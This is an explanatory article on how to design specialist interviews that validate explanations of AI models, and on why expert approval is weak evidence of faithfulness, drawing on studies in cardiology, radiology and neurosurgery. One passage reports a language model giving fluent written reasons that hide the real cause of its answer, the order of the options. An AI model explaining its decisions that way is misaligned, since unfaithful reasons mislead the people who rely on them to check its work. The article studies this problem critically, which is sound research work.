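# Interviewing specialists to validate explanations of AI models: how to design the study and what agreement shows

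## What specialists are asked to validate

Specialist validation is one way of testing explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. Researchers show a specialist, such as a cardiologist or radiologist, an explanation of why a model gave a certain output, and ask whether the explanation makes sense. Modern models need explaining largely because of their size. A neural network may have millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network rated one patient as high risk and the next as low. Developers therefore use a separate procedure, called an explanation method, to turn some part of the model's behaviour into a chart, a picture or a few sentences. If specialists approve of the result, developers often report the approval as validation.

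### Forms of explanation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. An explanation may cover the whole model or a single output. Specialists mostly see explanations of single outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, of which 49 offered only this kind.

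Five forms of explanation come up often. The examples below are invented. The heat map is for a model that reads chest X-rays, and the others are for a model that estimates a heart-failure patient's risk of sudden deterioration.

- SHAP values divide a prediction among its inputs, so that the average prediction plus all the values equals the prediction for this patient. If the average risk is 20% and this patient's is 45%, the bar chart might show +15 points for high creatinine, +14 for low sodium and −4 for age.
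- A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, such as a red patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray that the model rated as pneumonia.
- A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction: "with a creatinine of 1.1 instead of 2.3, the predicted risk would have been low."
- A rule gives conditions under which the model nearly always returns the same output: "if creatinine is above 2 and sodium is below 130, the predicted risk is high."
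- A language model's written reasons are sentences that it generates along with its answer: "The patient has gained three kilos in a week and is short of breath, which suggests fluid retention, so the risk is high."

SHAP was the most common method in the 213 cardiac studies covered by Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024) in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*. In the dental studies, a heat-map method called Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 recorded uses. The popularity of these methods is a poor guide to their quality. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners in *Position*. Of these, 53% said they had picked their method for its ease of implementation or its documentation, 47% for its popularity, and 29% for the rigorous research behind it.

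### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what a person already believes about the subject. A heat map for pneumonia is plausible if it marks the part of the lung where a radiologist would look for the disease. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Usefulness is whether an explanation measurably improves its user's decisions or understanding. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness". *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for faithfulness.

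In a hypothetical case, developers train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital takes far sicker patients, and its machines print the hospital's name in the corner of every film. The model learns to respond to that label and mostly ignores the lung, yet it scores well on new films from the same two hospitals. A second model, trained on films from a single hospital, where the label carries no information, does respond to the lung. A radiologist then looks at a heat map on a film that shows pneumonia, without knowing which model it came from.

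| | The map marks the cloudy patch in the lung | The map marks the hospital's label |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the lung | Plausible and faithful. "Yes, that is the pneumonia." | Implausible and unfaithful. "There is no disease in the corner of the film." |
| The model responds to the label | Plausible and unfaithful. "Yes, that is the pneumonia." | Implausible and faithful. "There is no disease in the corner of the film." |

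In each column, the radiologist's comment stays the same from row to row, although the model changes. The radiologist can see only whether the explanation is plausible, so the comment depends on that alone. In the bottom-left cell, the comment gives a specialist's approval to a model that will probably fail at a third hospital. In the bottom-right cell, the explanation method has exposed a fault in the model, as it was designed to, but a study that ranked methods by approval would mark it down. Lago and colleagues give a similar example of a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image. Nauta and colleagues, citing earlier work, make the general point that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method, and that you can't tell which by looking at it.

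To find out which row applies, researchers have to change the model or its inputs. One test covers the marked region and runs the model again. In the invented case, blanking out the label would disrupt the first model's predictions, while blanking out the lung would hardly affect them. Another test replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones. If the heat map looks the same afterwards, it cannot have reflected what the model learned. Lago and colleagues tried tests of this sort on two heat-map methods, using synthetic mammograms in which they knew the position of every lesion. One method did better on both plausibility and faithfulness, and neither result required a radiologist. These tests are not conclusive, because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, each captures a different aspect of faithfulness, so a method can pass some and fail others.

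The gap is easy to see in written reasons, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case in which a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose B, and its explanation was that throw-ins are common and a player as agile as Silva could well take one. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, and its explanation was that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. The order of the options seems to have decided the answer, but neither explanation mentions it. Someone who knew little about football might have accepted either explanation.

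An explanation can have the other two properties without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. They also mention counterfactual explanations that are perfectly faithful but depend on an impossible change, such as a change of age. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness. They suggest having these professionals do the task with and without the explanation, to see whether it makes them better or faster.

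### Where interviews fall among the kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the usual classification for tests of explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that evaluation in the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives by who the participants are and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Instead, a researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs that an explanation mentions. Faithfulness tests and automatic measures of plausibility are both of this kind. To evaluate a heat map, researchers often compare it with an outline of the lesion that radiologists drew earlier, so the standard is still specialists' opinion. They calculate intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the outline share divided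 by the total area they cover. A value of 1 means that the two coincide.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Prediction is the stricter test, because a participant can like an explanation and still fail to predict the output.

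Application-grounded evaluation measures how well specialists do their real work, or a shortened version of it. For a diagnostic model, that means doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped with the same task.

An interview fits none of these neatly. It involves the right people, but they comment on a case instead of treating one, and nobody measures their performance. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) set out to run an application-grounded evaluation of three forms of explanation with 15 German cardiovascular professionals. They did not claim the label in the end, because their early-warning system was an undeployed prototype and the setting did not fully resemble a real task. Others use the term more loosely. Salih and colleagues apply it to any assessment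 by experts in the field, and Nauta and colleagues to any user study with such experts. Readers who see the term in a paper should check whether anyone performed a task, since the looser usage gives an interview the credibility of a performance test. In the original scheme, an interview most resembles the choice between two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a basic test of face validity, meaning whether something looks right to the people who see it.

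### Why developers turn to specialists

Specialists know things that no test set contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute the demand for explanations to goals that cannot be fully specified. For instance, a clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Its accuracy figures will not reveal the omission, but a physician who learns what the model relies on may notice it. Lay people mostly cannot take the physician's place. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, and gives the example of people with no medical background judging a breast-cancer task.

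Specialists also remain responsible for the decisions they base on a model, as a cardiologist does when acting on a risk score. Haas and colleagues argue that clinicians must be able to check a prediction against their own expertise and decide when to override it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many clinical ones. A developer who never asks clinicians whether they can make sense of an explanation is largely assuming that they can.

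The remaining reason is the lack of ground truth for a model's reasoning. A biopsy or the course of the disease eventually shows whether a prediction was right, but nothing similar confirms the reasoning behind it. Agarwal and colleagues name this lack as the main obstacle to measuring faithfulness, and a specialist's view of what ought to have mattered is the obvious substitute. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) objects to the substitution. The paper argues that human labels are a sound standard for predictions because the aim there is to reproduce human judgment, whereas an explanation is tied to the decision process of one particular model, and people and models decide differently. A radiologist's reasons are therefore a good record of how radiologists recognise pneumonia, but they match the model's reasons only if the model works in the same way.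 The objection seems right about faithfulness, but specialists still have authority on whether a model *should* rely on something, which is often what a hospital wants to know.

### How often specialists are consulted

Less often than the arguments for consulting them would suggest, although the counts vary widely with the field and the method of counting.

The main reference for cardiology is the review by Salih and colleagues, whose search ended in August 2023. Almost half of its 213 studies did not evaluate their explanations at all, according to Haas and colleagues' summary, and 23 (11%) used the judgment of health professionals. Four of those 23 relied on a single expert. The most common form of evaluation was comparison with published findings, which checks plausibility without a specialist. Salih and colleagues warn that authors may pick the findings that agree with them. The experts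 agreed fully with the explanations in 11 studies, agreed partly in the other 12, and contradicted them in none.

Nauta and colleagues reviewed computer science more broadly, covering 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look convincing. About 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved specialists, or about one paper in twenty. But specialists' beliefs shaped far more of the evaluations. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (38%) measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven properties in the review.

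Newer counts from machine learning do not suggest that asking people has become more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies of any kind in 11%, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the authors' own reading in 88% of a small sample. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the team found candidates by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" and will have missed studies described without them.

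Informal consultation is more common than published studies. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, but only 12% had run a user study. Another 24% had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. These figures are rough because the survey had 34 respondents, who may have been more enthusiastic about explanations than most.

Medical studies vary in how often they involve clinicians. An August 2026 article, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, cites a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 cancer studies, 83% of which had excluded clinicians. A review by Al-Hammad and colleagues of 61 dental imaging studies from 2022 to 2026 found that clinicians or other experts had examined the explanations in 28 studies (46%), and that readers had assessed cases or model outputs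 in a structured way in 16 (26%). The higher share in dental imaging may reflect the different field and a broader definition of involvement as much as any change in practice. Of the 61 dental studies, 56 checked, usually by eye, that the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy, but none tested whether the explanations were faithful.

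## Why a specialist's approval can be weak evidence

A check that explanations point to a sensible part of the anatomy, like those in the dental studies, supports a method only through a further inference: specialists find the explanations sensible, so the method works. Authors seldom write this inference out, perhaps because it sounds too obvious. Written out, it has at least four premises:

1. Specialists approved because the explanations gave the reasons they expected.
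2. The model relied on the same reasons, so the explanations are faithful.
3. The method will do as well on other cases and other models.
4. Faithful explanations help the people who use them.

### Where the inference fails

*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) compared five heat-map methods on 100 images of melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the paper's authors, both dermatologists, scored each lesion for asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours, which are standard signs of the disease. They then scored the same features in the heat maps, without knowing which method had produced each map. Full or partial agreement between the two sets of scores ranged from 84.6% for the worst method to 93.6% for the best. The paper concludes that the maps agree significantly with the features dermatologists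 use.

Two design choices made high scores likely even if the maps had little to do with the model. Before classification, a separate program cut out each lesion and removed most of the surrounding skin, so a map could highlight little except the lesion. The team also used only melanomas that the model had classified correctly, so the dermatologists never saw a convincing map for a wrong answer. The result is consistent with a model that relied on asymmetry, borders and colour, but also with one that relied on something else inside the lesion.

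Some studies ask specialists questions that aren't about the model. For *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in 2026, three radiologists reviewed heat maps on 912 scans. They considered whether the marked regions were tumour, whether the map had missed anything worrying, and whether it included anything irrelevant. Radiologists can answer these questions, but all three are about the patient's lungs rather than the model. The team also measured the radiologists' accuracy with and without the maps, which is evidence of how useful the maps are. A 2025 review, *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, describes interviews with two neurosurgery experts in Ulm, who reportedly found a heat-map method valuable for making an opaque system transparent. The experts had no way to check whether the maps matched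 what the model did.

Approval on one set of cases is also weak evidence about the method in general. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh compared twelve heat-map methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee lesions. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside an outline of the lesion. A method's score on one task correlated only moderately with its score on the other. Scores were generally lower for knees, where the models were also less accurate (70% against 89%). A high plausibility score therefore depends partly on the model and the task, and a developer who applies the method to a new model can't count on another high score.

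In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and called the evidence on whether faithful explanations help "methodologically fragile". They found that heat-map explanations more often improved clinicians' perceptions, while the effect on decisions was less clear.

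The premise about the model's reasons matters most for validation. People who rely on it usually assume, without saying so, that the specialists would have noticed if the explanation had been unfaithful. The strength of the specialists' approval as evidence depends on how often they would have noticed.

### What one approval is worth

Approval is evidence of faithfulness only if specialists approve unfaithful explanations less often than faithful ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

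odds of faithfulness after an approval = odds before × (approval rate for faithful explanations ÷ approval rate for unfaithful ones)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists approve 85% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones. The ratio is then 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21. If a developer initially gave an explanation even odds of being faithful, a specialist's approval raises those odds to about 1.21 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 55%.

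Raising the 85% to 100% would increase the probability to only 59%. The probability depends much more on how often specialists approve false explanations.

| Approve faithful explanations | Approve unfaithful explanations | Likelihood ratio | Probability of faithfulness after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 4.25 | 81% |
| 85% | 70% | 1.21 | 55% |
| 85% | 85% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 13% |

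The last row describes a model with a serious fault, such as the hypothetical pneumonia model that responds to a hospital's label. Here, a specialist's approval is evidence *against* the explanation's faithfulness. But nobody knows in advance whether a model has this kind of fault, and people often ask for an explanation to find out.

A rejection can be stronger evidence than an approval. If specialists approve 85% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones, they reject 15% and 30% respectively, so one rejection halves the odds that an explanation is faithful and lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. If seven out of ten specialists approve and their verdicts are independent, the three rejections outweigh the seven approvals, and the probability again falls from 50% to about 33%. Papers that report only the percentage who approved can therefore make evidence against an explanation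 look like support, because 70% is the approval rate expected for unfaithful explanations.

The strength of ten approvals out of ten depends on whether the verdicts are independent, meaning that, given whether the explanation is faithful, one specialist's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If they are independent, the developer multiplies the odds by 1.21 ten times, which gives odds of about 7 to 1, or an 87% probability that the explanation is faithful. But independence is a strong assumption. Ten neurosurgeons who learned from the same textbooks that a tumour's bright rim indicates its grade will all look for the rim, and they will all approve if the map marks it and object if it doesn't. In the extreme case, the other nine verdicts always match the first, and the probability after ten approvals is still 55%, the same as after one.

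Adding more cases doesn't necessarily help. A method that always highlights the brightest object in a scan will win approval on every scan where that object is the tumour, whatever the model does. It is better to lower the approval rate for unfaithful explanations by choosing cases in which the model's reasons and the specialist's might differ, or at least to measure that rate by mixing in false explanations as decoys. A test on the model itself, such as randomising its parameters, may provide better evidence about faithfulness than any number of interviews.

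### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and their ratings

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) provides good data on specialists' approval in practice. The study recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, including 21 residents still in training, to decide from MRI scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a grade II or III glioma. Each doctor was given 25 scans, and 29 of the 35 finished them all. The model graded 22 of the 25 correctly (88%).

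For every scan, the doctor first gave a grade unaided, then a second after seeing the model's grade, and a final one after seeing a heat map. The doctor also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched "your clinical judgment", which is a measure of plausibility. The same group asked six neurosurgeons almost the same question for *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), and the doctors expected the highlights to fall on informative features inside the tumour.

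The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which had done best of 16 methods on a test of faithfulness. The researchers deleted parts of the scan in the map's order of importance and measured how much faster the model's accuracy fell than when they deleted parts at random. However, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 heat-map methods and reported that all of them had failed.

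| | Average accuracy | Answers changed at this step | Changed to right / to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 82.5% | | |
| After seeing the model's grade | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 36 / 8 |
| After seeing the heat map | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 9 / 4 |

The model's grade improved the doctors' accuracy, but the further gain from the maps was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.35). With both, the doctors did about as well as the model alone.

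Jin, Li and Hamarneh later reanalysed the 744 plausibility ratings. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions where the doctor's final grade agreed with the model's, and 3.82 for the 95 where it did not. The gap remained when they adjusted for how hard each scan was, and they take it as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's suggestion.

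That may be so, but the study's design cannot distinguish this explanation from others. A doctor may have accepted the grade because the map was convincing, or liked the map because he or she already agreed with the grade. The tumour may also have been so obvious that the doctor, the model and the map all picked it out, and the adjustment for difficulty, which relied on the average accuracy per scan, may not have removed this effect entirely. Agreement is also a poor measure of acceptance, because there were only two possible grades and 81% of the doctors' unaided answers already matched the model's. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge this and suggest that future studies ask doctors directly whether they accept or reject the model's suggestion.

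The order of events suggests that approval followed agreement. Only 13 of 759 answers changed after the doctors saw a map, so the maps can have changed very few minds, and most of the gap between 6.45 and 3.82 probably has another source. Jin and colleagues point out that the doctors may have anchored on their earlier answers, having already committed themselves twice. The wording of the question may also have contributed. A doctor who thinks a tumour is low-grade could reasonably answer that a map offered in support of a high grade doesn't match "your clinical judgment", even if the colour is in the right place.

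Ratings for single scans partly fit this reading. On one glioblastoma that the model graded correctly, only 19% of the doctors were right at first, and the map's average rating was 3.9. On another scan, the model and every doctor chose glioblastoma, and the map was rated 6.65, although the data set lists the tumour as grade II or III, a grade that Jin and colleagues question. But the maps for two other scans averaged about 6.1, even though the model got those scans right and more than half of the doctors initially got them wrong, so disagreement did not always lower the rating.

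Ratings differed even more between doctors than between scans. One resident gave all 25 maps a 10, and three other participants averaged below 1.5. The resident would apparently have given any map a 10, so that rating has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The near-constant low ratings are hardly more informative. In a study with only two or three specialists, the result could depend almost entirely on which of these people took part.

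Every map came from the same method, so the study also can't show whether doctors would have rated unfaithful maps lower. Testing that would require comparing their ratings of explanations that differ in faithfulness.

### Sixteen methods and their misleading explanations

A misleading explanation is a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction. Jin, Li and Hamarneh examined how often 16 heat-map methods produced them. They ran five versions of a brain-tumour model, differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training, on 74 test scans each, for a total of 370 predictions. For every method they calculated the average plausibility of its maps, again by overlap with the outlined tumour, and the percentage of maps that were highly plausible even though the model assigned a low probability to the correct grade. Methods with more plausible maps on average also had a higher percentage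 of misleading ones.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of scans, and one explanation method gives plausible maps on 40% of scans while another does so on 80%. If plausible maps are equally common whether the model is right or wrong, the first method gives a plausible map for a wrong prediction on 4% of all scans, and the second on 8%. A developer who picks the second method because specialists prefer it has doubled the number of wrong predictions that come with a convincing map. The result would be different only if plausible maps were more common for correct predictions. The group's earlier work on brain and knee scans found no statistically significant difference in plausibility scores between correct and incorrect predictions.

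Jin, Li and Hamarneh caution that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness as well as plausibility, so it is unknown whether the pattern would hold among methods that are all highly faithful. The same tendency appeared among five methods with similar, fairly high faithfulness, but five are too few for a statistical test.

A misleading explanation can also be faithful. A model may respond to the tumour, as it should, and still get the grade wrong. A neurosurgeon who approves the map is then right about where the model's answer came from, and is mistaken only if they treat the map as a reason to accept the grade. So this comparison mainly gives reason to doubt that the explanations are useful. It does not show that specialists prefer unfaithful ones.

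### Doctors who knew that an explanation was unfaithful

Most interviewers don't tell specialists how faithful an explanation is. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) did in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, where they showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. Each explanation came from a simple approximation of the model. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how often that approximation gave about the same output as the real model on slightly altered versions of the image. The researchers introduced participants to the score's meaning.

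The researchers invented both parts of each explanation. They drew the highlight by hand, on either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and set the score very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants classified each image themselves, then rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). Each image supposedly came from a different model with 97% accuracy.

One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. Only the students got a lesson on this beforehand, so they were the experts and the doctors were the lay people. The table gives the change in the average recommendation.

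| | Relevant instead of irrelevant highlight (score high / low) | High instead of low score (highlight relevant / irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | +1.81 / +1.11 | +0.82 / +0.11 |
| X-rays, students | +0.23 / 0 | +0.32 / +0.09 |
| Butterflies, students with a lesson | +1.50 / +1.05 | +0.50 / +0.05 |
| Butterflies, doctors without a lesson | −0.10 / +0.25 | +0.45 / +0.80 |

The +1.11 in the first row is striking because a faithfulness score (F value) of 0.05 means that the explanation has almost nothing to do with the model, so the position of the highlight should not have mattered. The doctors still thought much better of the model when the highlight was on the right part of the lung. One wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats". The butterfly results suggest that the cause was knowledge of the subject rather than anything peculiar to doctors, since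 a short lesson was enough to make students behave in the same way. In a third task, where everyone had a lesson, both groups judged the model by the highlight.

Han and colleagues conclude that specialists base their trust on agreement with prior knowledge, and lay people on faithfulness. The evidence is much better for the claim about specialists. Among lay people, only one effect of the score was statistically significant (the +0.80), and the students' responses to the X-rays hardly varied with either factor. The doctors may not have ignored the score entirely. Its effect on them was +0.82, with a p-value of 0.0026, which narrowly missed the threshold for significance after correction for 36 tests. (The paper gives this threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, which also fits the results it marks as significant.) The groups were small, the explanations were artificial,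 and the score was new and abstract to people who had looked at X-rays for years. Doctors with more practice in using such scores might weigh them differently.

### How confirmation comes about

Confirmation is approval that a specialist gives because an explanation agrees with something they already believe or a conclusion they share. Even careful specialists with no wish to please can give this kind of approval, although an interviewer who visibly hopes for it will make the problem worse.

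People check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, which is a form of confirmation bias. The neurosurgeons in the study by Jin and colleagues asked to see the heat map more often when the model's prediction differed from theirs. One said in an interview that he would scrutinise a map if it conflicted with his judgement, but that a map affirming his diagnosis was "not as relevant". This is a sensible use of a busy doctor's time, but in a validation study it means that the explanations specialists rate highest may be the ones they inspected least.

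Another of the neurosurgeons explained how he used the maps when he and the model disagreed. If the map had little overlap with the features he thought important, he became more confident that the model was wrong. If the map marked those features, he usually still kept his own grade. He reconsidered only when the map drew his attention to something he had missed. Only five doctors gave interviews, so we can't tell from them how common this habit is.

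People also judge reasons by their conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Many readers will accept this argument: all antibiotics are drugs, and some drugs are dangerous in pregnancy, so some antibiotics are dangerous in pregnancy. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The flaw is easier to see with "vitamin supplements for pregnant women" in place of "antibiotics". Similarly, a radiologist who can see that a patient has pneumonia may accept a poor reason for that diagnosis because the diagnosis is correct. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that people also reason in the other direction, normally taking a plausible explanation as a sign that the conclusion is true, because in conversation the two tend to go together. Developers of explanation methods have done little to ensure that a model's plausible explanations go with true conclusions.

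Specialists can also find a meaning in almost anything. A heat map marks a place without showing why it matters, so the viewer has to supply the reason. A patch over the edge of a tumour might mean that the model responded to the tumour's irregular outline, its brightness, the swelling around it or an artefact of the scanner. A neurosurgeon will tend to think of the medically relevant reasons and assume that the model used them. One interviewee said that if an accurate model kept highlighting "weird things" on one type of MRI image, he would think there might be something important there. He could be right, and discoveries may begin this way, but an unfaithful map from an accurate model would lead him to search for a meaning in the same way.

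A colleague of his tried to build such a story and failed. He wondered whether a highlighted region was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, then noticed more dead tissue elsewhere that the map hadn't marked, and gave up in confusion. This was a good test, because a real reason should apply wherever the same feature appears.

### What specialists do catch

Specialists do not approve every explanation. The average rating in the neurosurgeon study was 6.1 out of 10, and several doctors complained of colour in places unrelated to the tumour. One saw a map in which all the red lay outside the tumour, and said he would not trust the model even if its answer was correct. He added that this lowered his trust in that model but raised his trust in AI generally, because the system had let him see the problem. Developers hope people will use explanations this way, to find problems with a model.

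Doctors can also rate a map poorly even when they agree with the model's conclusion. The lowest-rated map of the 25, with an average of 3.1, belonged to a scan that the model had graded correctly, and 87% of the doctors had given the same grade unaided. So the 70% approval rate for unfaithful explanations in the earlier calculation is too high for methods whose failures look absurd. If an unfaithful method scatters colour over the whole brain, neurosurgeons will reject most of its maps, and their approval of a rival method is then some evidence that the rival is faithful. An unfaithful method is harder for them to detect if its maps highlight the tumour only because it is the most conspicuous thing in the scan.

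A different reply is that plausible explanations may tend to be faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found some support for this in the written reasons of six language models from Google's Gemma 2 family. To measure faithfulness, they changed a few key words in a question so that the correct answer changed. They then restored parts of the model's original internal activity, one at a time, and recorded how far each part brought back the original answer. They did the same for the model's explanation. An explanation scored high on faithfulness if the same parts mattered for both. On two sets of questions, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about common sense, the models with more plausible explanations had higher faithfulness scores.

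Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample, but there are other reasons for it. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, and one of its six criteria was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe. The faithfulness measure shows whether an answer and an explanation depend on the same internal activity, but an explanation could pass that test and still give a false account. Larger models, and those with extra training to follow instructions, also tended to do better at everything. On the common-sense questions, the weakest model answered 52% correctly and had a faithfulness score of −6 (on a scale from −100 to 100), while the strongest answered 95% correctly and scored 51. General ability could therefore have produced the whole correlation. The quality of explanations might still help a buyer choose between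 a weak model and a strong one, but a hospital that already has its model needs to know whether the explanations its doctors find convincing are more faithful than the ones they reject. A comparison of averages across six models cannot show that.

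## Choosing the claim, the specialists and the cases

Developers who report that specialists validated an explanation method could be claiming that specialists understand the explanations, or that the explanations are plausible, faithful or useful. Different evidence would refute each of these four claims, and interviews can supply only some of it.

| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | Can interviews test it? |
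|---|---|---|
| Specialists understand the explanation | They misread what a colour or bar stands for, or cannot use the explanation to predict the model's output on a similar case | Yes, if the interviewer sets them tasks |
| It matches accepted knowledge | It gives different reasons from those that specialists wrote down before seeing it | Yes, if the specialists agree with each other |
| It describes the model | It stays the same when researchers scramble the model, or deleting the inputs it ranks highest hardly changes the output | No |
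| It improves decisions | Specialists do no better with it than with the prediction alone, or accept more wrong predictions | No, this takes an experiment |

Asking specialists whether an explanation is clear does not test whether they understand it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists and six kinds of model output, in which the doctors often overestimated their understanding.

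Many studies never choose a claim to test. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, classified 387 studies and found that 280 of them (72%) presented an explanation with no identifiable evaluation. Only 17 reported an evaluation, of which ten used experts or readers, four used a numerical test, and three measured clinical usefulness. The review relied mostly on abstracts and other indexed information, so it will have missed evaluations that appear only in the full text. It recommends making explanation claims testable. "Radiologists find the heat maps meaningful" is hard to refute, so a better claim would be "In at least 80% of pneumonia cases, the heat map marks the area that the radiologist had already outlined", which could turn out to be false.

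### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Lago and colleagues set no pass marks in their framework and leave developers to define and justify their own for each application. Developers should do this before they see any results, because the same ratings can often support opposite verdicts.

Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, asked 21 ophthalmologists to rate three heat-map methods on cross-sectional scans of the retina. The doctors scored how well the highlighted region fitted the model's diagnosis, from 0 to 4. The best method, which the team had developed itself, averaged 2.49 on ten scans, and 61% of its ratings were a 3 or a 4. When four of the doctors rated 20 more scans, the average fell only slightly, to 2.33, but the share of 3s and 4s fell to 36%.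 If the pass rule had been that at least half the ratings must be 3 or 4, the method would have passed on the first set and failed on the second. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the ratings could pick one that gave the result they wanted.

Some measures almost never produce a negative result. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 22 imaging studies explicitly measured whether clinicians found explanations useful for their work. Of these, 20 reported a positive result, two a mixed one, and none a null or negative one. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions, and two of those were positive and two negative. Explanations may really be useful and occasionally unsafe, but it is also easy to tell a researcher that something looks useful, so a study that relies on this question has little chance of a negative result.

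The plan should therefore state the measure, the pass mark and what the researchers will conclude if the explanations miss it. For example, it could say, "If specialists approve fewer than 80% of the real explanations, or approve decoys nearly as often, we will report that the interviews did not support the method." Researchers who only want to explore what cardiologists think of an explanation don't need a pass mark, but they shouldn't then report that they validated it.

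### Checks that need no specialist

A computer can find several faults more cheaply than a radiologist can, and some of them would make the interviews pointless.

The first step is to measure the model's accuracy separately for each disease, hospital, scanner and patient group. The retinal model in the study by Maliagkani and colleagues was 91.8% accurate on scans from an institute that had supplied no training data. It recognised 98% of cases of choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels, but only 78% of cases of central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina. Specialists' approval of the maps for one disease is weak evidence about the other. Measuring accuracy separately can also expose shortcuts. The hypothetical pneumonia model that responds to a hospital's label looks accurate when films from both hospitals are pooled, but within either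 hospital every film has the same label, so the model can hardly tell sick patients from healthy ones. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* warns that the usual tests of explanations often fail to detect shortcuts, and that the test results may mislead if developers haven't dealt with shortcuts beforehand.

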